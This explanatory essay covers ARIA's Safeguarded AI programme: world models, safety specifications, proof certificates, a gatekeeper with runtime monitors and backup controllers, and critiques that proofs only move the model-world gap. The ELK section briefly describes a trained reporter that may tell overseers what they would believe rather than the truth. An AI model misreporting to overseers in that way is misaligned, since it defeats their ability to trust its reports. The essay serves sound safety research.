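# Can ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ground formal models in reality? The critiques and the replies

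## The programme and its three-part design

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research in the UK. Its original plan was to let a powerful AI system act in the world only once a computer had checked a mathematical proof that the system would stay within agreed limits. The proof would be about a mathematical model of the world. Critics argue that it would establish nothing about the world unless the model was right, and that the plan therefore only moves the difficulty from the AI system to the model. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed the programme and was its first director, expected people to be able to read, audit and correct such a model.

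### Formal verification on a small example

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property for every input it could receive. Testing can miss an input that fails, even after a million others have been tried.

The beginners' guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, works through a short program that computes absolute values. Given a whole number x, the program returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The programmer adds a line stating that the result is never negative, and Dafny tries to prove it. The proof has two cases. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero. If x is zero or more, it returns x, which is not negative. These cases cover every whole number, so the claim is proved for infinitely many inputs without anyone running the program.

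The proof doesn't show that the claim captures what the programmer wanted. Dafny also accepts a program that always returns 0, since 0 isn't negative. To rule that program out, the programmer has to add to the claim that the result equals x or −x.

It also assumes that numbers in the machine behave like numbers in the proof. Dafny's integers can be any size, but many programs store integers in 32 bits, which limits them to values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart, so Java's absolute-value function returns a negative number for it. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative* check warns programmers about this problem. A proof about integers of any size would be valid but would not cover this case. The user also has to trust the prover, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, and the chip that runs them.

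### World model, specification and verifier

For an absolute-value program, the property of interest relates the input number to the output number. An AI system that runs machinery is harder to deal with, because people care about what happens after its output leaves the program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that tackle this problem with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the environment can change, including in response to what the AI system does. A *safety specification* states, in the world model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

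An electricity grid, one of the programme's own candidates, can illustrate a safety specification. Britain's grid runs on alternating current at about 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, according to *What is frequency?* by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the two second by second. NESO's rules require a steady frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, according to its *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*. After a credible loss, such as a generator disconnecting, the frequency should stay between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz. Adding a probability to this last rule would make it a safety specification.

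The simplest world model for it is one textbook equation:

rate of change of frequency = 50 × (supply − demand) ÷ (2 × E)

Here E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning generators, whose inertia slows any change in frequency. Suppose E is 100 gigawatt-seconds and a 1-gigawatt power station trips. The frequency starts to fall at 0.25 Hz per second, and if nothing responded it would pass 49.2 Hz in a little over three seconds. Real models include much more. The one behind NESO's 2025 frequency-risk report simulates how frequency changes after an imbalance, accounting for demand, inertia, knock-on disconnections and the reserves that respond.

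Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes. For example, an AI controller that sends orders to power stations might have the rule "Never order a station to exceed its rated capacity." A verifier can check this by examining the controller, because the rule concerns only the orders. Checking the rule "Never let the frequency fall below 49.2 Hz" also requires a description of how the grid behaves, because this rule concerns an outcome, as rules about harm do.

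The programme's founding plan, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, or thesis v1, includes a sample specification that shows where the world model enters. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

P( someone is harmed in WorldModel(AIController, ω), and that person is unharmed in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one way in which all the unknowns, such as the weather, breakdowns and the evening's demand, could turn out. For each ω, the formula compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI in charge and one in which it does nothing. It counts only people who are harmed in the first run but not in the second, which excludes harm from a blackout that would have happened anyway. The total probability of such cases must stay below one in ten thousand. The formula needs the world model because "harmed" refers to what happens to people in these runs.

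A world model can allow for more than one possible future. Some unknowns, such as turbine failures, can be given a probability. For others, such as what a particular person will decide to do, the modeller may have no defensible probability. This is called Knightian uncertainty, and the verifier handles it by showing that the specification holds for every case in a set of possibilities.

Verifiers also differ in what they deliver, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold relative to the world model. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check.

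Thesis v1 relies on *proof certificates* for the higher levels. A certificate records an argument in a form that a small, trusted program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. One kind on Dalrymple's list, the barrier certificate, is a formula B that assigns a number to every state of the grid. B must be zero or less in every permitted starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and it must never increase as the model runs forward. No run of the model can then pass from a permitted start to an unsafe state, since B would have to rise on the way. Finding a suitable B for a large grid might take an enormous search, but checking one is a much smaller job. Dalrymple wanted to hand the search to powerful, opaque AI systems because a wrong certificate would fail the check regardless of what the system that wrote it was trying to do.

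### The gatekeeper workflow, on the grid

Thesis v1 assembles these parts into a *gatekeeper*, a safeguard that lets an AI system act only if its behaviour has passed verification. Dalrymple contrasts it with the usual ways of testing AI models, in which evaluators try a finite set of questions or skilled users hunt for bad answers. The gatekeeper is meant to establish that, for every starting condition C in an infinite family I, the probability that the system goes on to do something unsafe is at most p per cent. In the grid example that follows, the details are illustrative, but the steps and their order are Dalrymple's.

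Developers start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available, and train several copies of it for different jobs. One copy talks with the people whom the system will affect about risks and benefits, and turns their answers into "patches", or proposed edits, to the safety specification. For the grid, a patch might require that, after the loss of any single generator, the frequency stay above 49.2 Hz in all but one case in ten thousand. Other copies propose patches to the world model, drawing on scientific papers, measured data and conversations with engineers. These patches might cover how fast batteries respond or how wind output varies through a winter night. Thesis v1 limits the copies that do this drafting to roughly human-level ability.

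Every patch then goes into a version control system, which keeps a history of changes like the ones software teams keep for code, and people audit and review each patch. Dalrymple hopes that models that pass this review can serve as ground truth about what might happen once the system is running. The review produces the full specification, including the family I. For the grid, I might contain every combination of demand, weather and available power stations that the auditors consider plausible.

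The trainers start work on the controller only at this stage. Another copy of the frontier model learns to run the simulated grid by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and the training favours controllers that are easy to verify as well as good at the task. Meanwhile, another AI system searches for a certificate. If the verifier instead finds a counterexample, such as a windy night when few heavy generators are spinning and the largest undersea cable fails, the trainers can give that case to the controller as practice. These systems can be strongly superhuman because the safety argument does not depend on trusting them.

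A formally verified proof checker then checks the certificate. If the checker accepts it, the operators may deploy the controller on the real grid. If not, the controller stays in simulation.

Thesis v1 adds some protection after deployment. In one design, before the controller takes each action, a fast verifier checks whether a *backup controller* could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. The backup is a simpler program designed only for safety; on a grid it might hold large reserves ready regardless of cost. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. It can do so safely because the check on the previous action established that it could recover from the current state. A *runtime monitor* also compares sensor readings with what the model allows, and raises an alarm if, for instance, the frequency drops faster than the model allows.

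### What ARIA set out to fund

ARIA backs work that it thinks would probably not happen without it. In AI safety, it planned to leave research that directly informs policy to the government's AI Safety Institute and to focus on fundamental research that might pay off in three to ten years. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023) sets out the beliefs behind the programme, including that people will eventually be able to build auditable models covering the physical and social conditions of human flourishing. The design goes back to December 2022, when Dalrymple, under his online name davidad, proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that learning a world model, using it to plan, and acting should be kept separate.

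The funding was to last four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Work began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains as technical advisor.

Thesis v1 divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a sceptical claim. For the first, which Dalrymple called scaffolding and ARIA now calls tooling, the claim was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. This area was to produce a language for writing world models and specifications, a proof checker, and software that lets experts who are not mathematicians use both. ARIA funded 22 projects in its theory strand alone and asked the teams to jointly write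 a single dissertation-length definition of the languages.

The second area, machine learning, was meant to refute the claim that AI systems with provable safety could never compete economically. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to train the AI systems that draft models, search for proofs and control equipment, but it later cancelled this area.

The third area, applications, was meant to answer the objection that no one would use such systems even if they worked. Candidates included electricity grids, clinical trials, supply chains and mobile networks. Dalrymple wanted early demonstrations in fields where scientists already understood and could measure the phenomena, and where the difficulty came mostly from the number of components.

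*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in May 2024, three months after the first version of the thesis. Dalrymple and Ammann both co-wrote it, and it lists Safeguarded AI as a central example of the family of approaches it defines. When Dalrymple revised the thesis later that year, he used the paper's scales to set targets for the machine-learning area, whose world models were to reach levels 2 to 4 out of 5. At level 2, machine learning generates candidate models and people test them against their own models; at level 3, human experts have fully audited the model; at level 4, someone has proved that the model follows soundly from physical law.

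The target for verification was levels 7 to 9, which was looser than the first version, which required proofs. Level 7 allows a risk estimate that would become correct if the computation ran forever, provided the method also actively searches for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues set the threshold for a strong guarantee at level 8.

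## What it means to ground a formal model

Every guarantee on the verification scale is relative to the world model. A certificate may show that the simulated frequency never falls below 49.2 Hz, but grid operators can rely on it only if they have reason to think the simulation matches the real grid in the respects that matter. Grounding a model means supplying that reason. The word is used for several different relations, however, and Dalrymple shifts between them.

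### What Dalrymple claimed

In thesis v1, Dalrymple wrote that teams of people must audit the programme's mathematical models so that the models can serve as "ground truth" about the bounds of what might happen where the AI system operates, and as a root of trust for certifying the system. In computer security, a root of trust is the component that all the other checks depend on and none of them verifies. Dalrymple promised only bounds, so a model of a grid must include what the grid does tonight among its possible outcomes, but it need not predict which outcome will occur.

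To answer the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, the programme's tooling area planned to have experts model power grids, epidemics or research roadmaps. This could show that people can write specifications, but showing that the specifications accurately describe a real grid or epidemic would take separate evidence. Sceptics doubt both that people can write such specifications and that they would be accurate.

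Dalrymple had described the link to reality more fully in August 2023, six months before the thesis. He conceded that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify, because it is difficult to connect high-level human concepts with the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can act. He proposed that AI systems of roughly human ability formalise scientific models, from quantum chemistry up to the dynamics of the atmosphere, and the relations between successive levels of description. People could then write specifications in high-level terms, each with an explainable grounding in physical phenomena. He expected the physics to keep holding however much powerful AI changed the world, and scientific explanations to be compact enough for people to understand.

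He also argued that people need not be able to follow a superhuman system's plan. A plan for running a continent's grid might be too complex for any team of reviewers to follow, but he thought they could still check the specification and the ontology (the kinds of things and relations that the model contains), because scientific principles are much simpler than engineering blueprints. In the discussion that followed, Dalrymple agreed that a framework for composing such models was the hard part, and he put the chance of the whole plan working in time at about 30 per cent.

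### Semantics, audit and truth

A proof about a formula supports a conclusion about a grid only if three links hold, and any one of them can fail even when the other two hold.

A formal semantics is a set of rules that gives every expression in a modelling language an exact meaning by linking it to a mathematical object. For the equation for the grid's frequency, the rules establish that supply and demand stand for functions of time, that E stands for a positive number, and that the whole equation picks out the frequency curves whose slope obeys it. In thesis v1, every model has a state space, the set of all conditions the system could be in, and a dynamics, which Dalrymple defines broadly as any rule that lets someone deduce facts about some observable quantities from facts about others. ARIA asked its theory teams for this semantics and for a syntax consisting of operations for building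 large models out of small ones and data structures that a version control system can track. Two programs that load the same model must then agree on what follows from it, and a proof checker has definite statements to check.

An audit tests whether a reader can understand the mathematical object. An engineer who reads the grid equation should learn which quantities it relates, what it leaves out, and what it implies for a winter night with few generators spinning. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie describe people verifying the world model line by line. Thesis v1 therefore requires a modelling language that people can understand and that is amenable to formal methods.

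No language can supply the remaining link, from the mathematical object to the world. Suppose E is 100 gigawatt-seconds in the model, but the generators now spinning store only 70. If a 1-gigawatt power station trips, the frequency will fall at about 0.36 Hz per second instead of 0.25, and pass 49.2 Hz after 2.2 seconds instead of 3.2. Reserves that need three seconds to respond would act in time in the simulation but too late on the real grid. The equation still has an exact meaning, and every auditor still understands it, but it is false for the real grid.

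In his 2022 proposal, davidad called the underlying assumption the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive world model that people understand as well as existing science and that covers enough of the critical dynamics accurately enough for the plan. The model's accuracy needs separate evidence, because people can understand a model that is inaccurate.

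Kolly and Segerie listed several obstacles to making the model accurate. Much of what people know isn't in a form computers can use, and it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation a sufficient model would have to include. They thought the model could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because a system that passed verification would be too cautious to interfere with risky physics experiments. Dalrymple agreed that building the model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found that cost estimate very implausible, and also doubted that anyone could use the approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory.

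### A true proof about "Injured"

The sample specification in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) limits the harm that the AI adds compared with doing nothing. It can show how semantics and audit succeed while truth fails. Its central predicate takes a person and a state of the model and returns true or false. The thesis originally called this predicate "Harmed", and Dalrymple's revision of August 2024 calls it "Injured". Dalrymple leaves its definition open and notes only that modellers can write it in the same language as the dynamics.

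In an invented example, the modellers of a local grid are worried about a patient who depends on a ventilator at home. They define Injured as true of a person who needs a ventilator that has stopped. In the model, the ventilator stops once the power has been off for longer than its battery lasts, and the modellers enter the manufacturer's rating of four hours. The way the AI controller runs the grid creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a two-hour power cut at the patient's home, and a one-in-a-million chance of a cut longer than four hours. Neither cut would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In the model, only the longer cut injures anyone, so the probability of injury is one in a million. This is far below the limit of one in ten thousand, and a certificate stating this passes every check.

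But the battery is old and runs down in ninety minutes, so the two-hour cut is dangerous too. The real probability of injury is about one in a thousand, ten times the limit. The predicate has an exact meaning, and a doctor and an engineer could both understand it completely and still approve the figure of four hours, since it is the one on the label. Someone has to test the battery to find the mistake, because reading the model can't show whether the variable matches the actual battery.

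The modellers could make a different mistake and define Injured too narrowly, leaving out people hurt at road junctions where the power cut has put out the traffic lights. The specification would then differ from what people meant by it, even if the model correctly predicted which junctions would go dark. Auditors have a better chance of noticing this mistake, because they can compare the definition with what they care about without measuring anything.

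The comparison with doing nothing creates another difficulty. The grid's operators can measure what happens on a given evening after the AI gives its orders, but they have to use other evenings or other grids to infer the other half of the formula, which is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Some comparison of this kind still seems unavoidable, because Richens, Beard and Thompson showed in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that any definition of harm based only on what actually happens fails to identify harmful actions in certain scenarios.

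### Why the programme wants a meta-ontology

A model can also be false because its language cannot express what happens. If the programme built a fixed ontology into its language, listing, say, generators, cables and customers, modellers could never describe anything the language's designers had not thought of. Dalrymple argues against this by drawing on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers who used general methods and more computing power had repeatedly outperformed those who built human knowledge into AI systems. Dalrymple quotes Sutton's recommendation to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

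The goal of the tooling area is therefore a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which people can write many different ontologies. Thesis v1 gives two existing examples. The Semantic Web, a family of standards for publishing data, lets people state relations between named things without anyone first deciding which things or relations exist. Ordinary differential equations let a modeller describe any set of quantities whose rates of change depend on their current values, whether they are frequencies or infection counts.

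Sutton's argument goes further than Dalrymple takes it. Sutton wanted AI systems to discover the world's complexity for themselves, and he did not ask that people be able to read the result. Dalrymple would let AI systems draft a model's contents but insists that human experts supervise and audit them. Sutton's essay supports using a flexible language, but if anything it counts against the hope that an accurate model written in that language will stay readable.

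An appendix to thesis v1 lists the modelling languages that the new one should unify, and a grid could use most of them:

- Differential equations describe how the frequency changes.
- Markov processes, in which a system jumps between states with given probabilities, suit power stations that break down and return to service.
- Hybrid systems combine continuous change with sudden switches, such as a relay that disconnects a town when the frequency falls too low.
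- Petri nets, which track tokens moving through a network, can represent repair crews and spare parts.
- Structural causal models represent what would change if someone intervened, for instance by closing a power station.

The semantics must cover models with infinitely many states and handle probability and Knightian uncertainty together. Dalrymple includes Knightian uncertainty because some spaces of possibilities have no probability measure, not even a natural way of treating every case as equally likely.

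Models from different fields should also connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a grid model. Kolly and Segerie add that a world model has to work at several scales. If a robot is running a chemistry experiment, the model needs the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion, but for most other tasks it can ignore molecules. Kolly and Segerie also expect a collection of world models instead of one where scientists have competing theories.

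Thesis v2, the rewritten plan that Ammann published in May 2026, keeps the meta-ontology as a "common substrate" for more specialised languages. It bases the design on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine, and compares the ambition to that of the 1970 relational model, which most business databases still use.

The comparison also shows that such a language cannot guarantee that a model is accurate, since even a perfectly ordered database can hold false records. A richer modelling language lets people describe batteries that age, but they can still write that a battery lasts four hours when it lasts ninety minutes.

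### Which things the variables refer to

*Ontology identification* means establishing which real things a model's variables refer to. It is hardest for machine-learned models. A neural network may predict blackouts well, but its internal state is a long list of numbers, none of them labelled "frequency" or "injured".

Paul Christiano and collaborators studied a version of this problem, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there, but the footage may not show this if a thief has tampered with the camera. The owner can train a second program, a "reporter", to answer from the first system's internal state, but only on cases where people already know the answer. The reporter may then learn to say what a person watching the footage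 would believe.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, raises the same difficulty in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Developers can query a trained model about a variable only if they give it examples of that variable, but the questions people care about may concern things nobody observes directly. A preference for simple reporters may not help either. One comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggests that this preference could rule out the honest reporter, which may not be simple if it has to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor.

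Dalrymple's plan is partly a way around these problems. In 2022, he judged it much more plausible that people could obtain a sufficient model they understood than that they could extract latent knowledge from a system trained end to end. Kolly and Segerie say the plan assumes that reverse-engineering an arbitrary network will not be feasible and that building an understandable model step by step would be easier. A modeller who writes "battery life" knows what she means by it, so nobody has to decode it.

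The advantage is greatest when an instrument measures the variable. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their ears are safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. A sound meter connects that variable to the world, and engineers know how to calibrate one.

The writer of a model can settle what they mean by its variables, but something still has to connect those variables to the sensor readings a controller receives. Kolly and Segerie describe the formal world model as having two parts. A transition model takes a state and an action and gives the range of possible next states. An observation function takes a state and gives the partial view of it that sensors would provide. If the observation function is wrong, the controller will act on a mistaken picture of the grid even when the transition model is perfect.

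The grid equation, for example, has a single variable for frequency, but in the first moments after a power station trips, the frequency falls sooner near the station than at the other end of the country. Meters in Cornwall and the north of Scotland would briefly show different frequencies, and neither would be faulty. The modeller has to decide which reading, or which average, the variable stands for. In a footnote to the 2022 proposal, davidad planned to specify "bridge rules" together with a fixed boundary between the AI system and the world it acts on.

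No instrument can measure a term like "injured" directly. Someone has to decide whether a panic attack in a stalled lift counts, and then find data. Hospital admissions will miss injured people who stay at home. Two careful teams could therefore count different numbers of injuries for the same evening.

Some specifications would bring back even the original decoding problem. At one level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for safety specifications, the top of the specification is written in logic, but uninterpreted neural components determine which physical states a human concept covers. For example, a network might decide whether a given state counts as an injury. Its designers would then face the ELK problem inside the specification, where a mistake changes what the verifier proves. A milder form of the problem could arise wherever an AI system drafts the world model, because a variable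 with a readable name may not behave as the name suggests. Dalrymple noted in 2022 that his plan and ELK shared the research direction of finding the gaps between ontologies that people understand and those that machines learn.

Human authorship avoids the hardest form of ontology identification, as long as people really write the definitions, but they still have to measure what they define. The gain is large for frequency, voltage and temperature, which engineers have long known how to measure. It is smaller for injury or deception, because people disagree about the cases and no instrument can settle them. The connection between the model and the world can also fail later. Researchers at the University of York (2026) point out that a system on the road has to keep checking whether its assumptions still hold as visibility or confidence in its sensors drops.

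### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The first two columns below follow their scale, and the third gives the reason there would be, at each level, to believe the model is true.

| Level | World model | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design. | None that anyone can inspect |
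| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | It has predicted past data well |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | It agrees with existing science |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Experts accept it, on whatever evidence they consulted |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Physics, together with measured starting conditions |
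| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. | None needed |

Level 1 is weak because many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in situations unlike their training data, as grid emergencies often are. The Level 2 test would catch a generator that gave almost no weight to, say, the standard grid equation. It would catch much less where scientists have no good model for comparison. In principle, Bayesian methods make a learned model more cautious by spreading probability over every theory that fits the data. Exact calculation is usually intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues look to neural networks and sampling methods for approximations that improve with more computation. More computation brings the answer closer to what the data support, but that answer may still be wrong about conditions the data never covered.

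A Level 3 model could contain the four-hour battery. A full audit would remove it only if one of the experts asked for test results or knew from experience that old batteries fail early.

The grid equation shows what Level 4 would add. The energy of a spinning generator is proportional to the square of its speed, and the frequency is proportional to that speed. When demand exceeds supply, the shortfall comes out of this energy. Writing E for the energy and f for the frequency, conservation of energy gives:

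supply − demand = rate of change of E = 2 × E × (rate of change of f) ÷ f

Setting f to 50 and rearranging gives the grid equation. Its form is therefore about as trustworthy as the conservation of energy, provided that the frequency stays close to 50 Hz and the generators turn together. But the value of E depends on which power stations are running tonight, so no law of physics fixes it.

Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about poisons. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to establish whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that must be observed. They also want the specification to keep the system within the range where current physical theories are known to be accurate. They see the immense computation that such models and proofs would need as the main obstacle. To reduce the computation, they suggest stacking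 approximations, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

They also place models that engineers write entirely by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because an engineer may understand every assumption in such a model without having proved any of it from physics.

Level 5 asks for specifications that hold whatever the world is like, so it doesn't depend on a model of the world being true. "Never order a station to exceed its rated capacity" could meet that standard, but "Never let the frequency fall below 49.2 Hz" could not, because in some possible world every power station fails at once. Most rules about harm can't meet it either, for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect systems to mix levels, perhaps with Level 5 for the sensors and a weaker level for people and institutions.

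The gatekeeper workflow belongs at Level 3, in the middle of the programme's target range, because people must audit every patch before the model can count as ground truth. Before that audit, the AI systems' drafts are at Level 2. Level 4 might be achievable for parts of a model that have a short derivation from physics, such as the grid equation. For everything else, the programme's ground truth depends on experts' judgement and the measurements available to them.

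The choice of applications was meant to make that judgement easier. Dalrymple asked for phenomena that scientists already understood and could measure, and he wanted to avoid systems in which tiny differences in starting conditions make predictions unreliable. His list of candidates nevertheless included weather forecasting, the standard example of such a system.

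## The argument that proof only moves the gap

The wrong battery life in the ventilator example is a *model-world gap*, a difference between what the model allows to happen and what can actually happen. The narrow definition of "Injured" is a *specification-intent gap*, a difference between what the specification requires and what people meant by it. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that a proof closes neither gap, and that closing them is the original safety problem, moved to the model and the specification.

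### The exchange of 2024 and 2025

Andrew Dickson published the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in August 2024, three months after the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a shorter case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann (2025) replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treating them as the two most substantive critiques available at the time, and the argument continued in the comments.

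The first limitation Dickson lists is that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. In a passage that Ammann quotes, Dickson wrote that any guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had formally verified that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but they had proved nothing about the physical process of landing. A short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the software from running.

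Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs by searching for inputs that break a stated property. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds separates four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. On the grid, these might be "no patient loses power for long", a formula about frequency and outages, the controller's code, and the cables and power stations. Each step between levels can fail. Hatfield-Dodds said that people who supply a world model, a specification and a verifier haven't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". They still have to convince others that the model matches the world closely enough. At that point Hatfield-Dodds would rather they did threat modelling directly, listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would or wouldn't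 happen.

Neither critic rejects formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds wants it to be one of several methods, and Dickson wrote that the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers used formal models only for rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann called the choice between certainty and rough estimates a false dichotomy, since a verifier can also prove an upper bound on a probability.

Ammann immediately conceded the main point, that the guarantees are about a model and no model represents the world perfectly. Ammann defended only the claim that the approach deserves serious investment, which is weaker than saying it will succeed. Part of the defence was technical, and relied on models loose enough to be true without being exact and on monitors that detect when a model is failing. The rest concerned what any safety method has to assume.

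In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such loose models could be both sound and informative. The comment also called monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The objection about monitoring would be fair against an unconditional guarantee, but Ammann's guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring is a way to check that.

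### The premises

Neither critic sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need five claims:

1. The theorem that a verifier proves is about a formal model.
2. Safety is about what happens in the world.
3. A conclusion about safety therefore needs a *bridging claim*, which is that the model describes the world well enough for the property in question.
4. Nobody can prove the bridging claim mathematically.
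5. Establishing the bridging claim is as hard as establishing directly that the AI system is safe.

Both sides accept the argument as far as the point that the bridging claim cannot be proved. Ammann concedes that a model differs from the world, and also says that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. Even a Level 4 model, derived from physical law, rests on experiments and measured starting conditions.

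Dickson points to another easily overlooked bridging claim, that the machine in use is the one the certificate describes. Its wiring may differ from the design, or someone may have added a backdoor. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and agrees that people would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Engineers call everything that a proof relies on but doesn't establish the *trust base*. Authentication makes the trust base smaller but never eliminates it.

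The dispute is therefore about whether getting the formal model right is as hard as the problem it replaces. Dickson expects AI to help more with proving theorems than with modelling and specification, where many of the greatest challenges arise. Hatfield-Dodds's preference for direct threat modelling makes sense only if using a formal model saves little work. Ammann thinks AI assistants will soon greatly reduce the work of writing models, as they have already done for ordinary software.

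Instead of assuming equal difficulty, the critics could rely on the weaker premise that the bridging claim is too hard to establish in time for the systems people worry about most. If building a trustworthy model of a hospital's patients took fifty years, it would hardly matter that testing every possible controller would take a hundred. This premise is a forecast about particular fields, and it could be right for medicine but wrong for electricity.

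### What the older versions add

Computer scientists had the same argument about ordinary programs decades earlier. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that programmers could not gain confidence in software the way mathematicians gain confidence in theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they said, because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, and nobody would do this for the verification of a program. Their example was a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They argued that because no one would ever read the proof, believing it would be an act of blind faith.

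Their paper also contains the oldest clear statement of the bridging problem in this debate. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must itself be informal. De Millo and colleagues found this self-evident and were surprised that it was controversial. They added that checking a program against a specification is useful only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, when a check fails, programmers change the program in light of the specification, or the specification in light of the program, until the two agree, so a misunderstanding common to both can survive every revision.

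They also worried that designers who believe a system is provably right tend to remove the redundancy they built in when they were less sure. When the system does fail, it fails badly, which De Millo and colleagues call the "Titanic effect". Their evidence was Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because errors should not occur in verified programs.

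Parts of the paper have aged badly. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program, but Ammann can cite seL4, a fully verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). The paper is still contentious. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, wrote in a comment on the reply that the 1979 paper set computer science back by decades. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) recounts that when Harry Lewis of Harvard was collecting 46 classic papers for a book, a colleague urged him to drop this one on the grounds that it was a polemical overreach.

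The complaint about unread proofs is also weaker against Safeguarded AI, because a program checks each certificate and people have to read only the world model and the specification. In effect, Dalrymple moved the social process that De Millo and colleagues valued from the proof to the model, and their own argument about the informal step suggests it belongs there.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, explains why the informal step can never disappear. On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The people who assessed the alarm doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and the signal turned out to be radar reflected from the rising moon. The system's designers had not thought of the moon. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably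 not have helped, because the designers would have based both the program and its specification on the same incomplete model.

Smith pictures three boxes in a row: the computer, the model and the world. Logicians have a precise account of how a program relates to a model. According to Smith, nobody has a theory of how a model relates to the world, and it is uncertain whether such a theory could be formal. A proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead.

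A program may be compatible with its specification and still be of little use, as with the Dafny program that always returned 0. Fixing the specification once may not be enough. Smith gives the example of a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14. If the specification is then changed to rule out 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

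Smith argues that even a careful model leaves a gap, because models are useful only when they leave things out. A model for prescribing drugs includes the patient's weight and ignores their taste in music, and a model that ignored nothing would be too complex to use. Actions aren't limited to what the model includes, since a drug enters the whole patient. Every model that guides action therefore omits something about whatever the action affects, and nobody can be sure in advance that the omission is harmless.

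But Smith didn't think all subjects were equally hard to model. Warehouse stocks and flight paths, unlike negotiations and teaching, are "systematic" in the sense that people can say in advance which objects and relationships matter. Thesis v1 chose its applications on similar grounds.

The philosopher James Fetzer took the argument furthest in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that people can verify an algorithm deductively, because it is a logical structure, but not a program, because it has causal effects in a physical machine. He concluded that a complete guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument applies to short, elegant proofs as much as to the long, unreadable ones that De Millo and colleagues had objected to.

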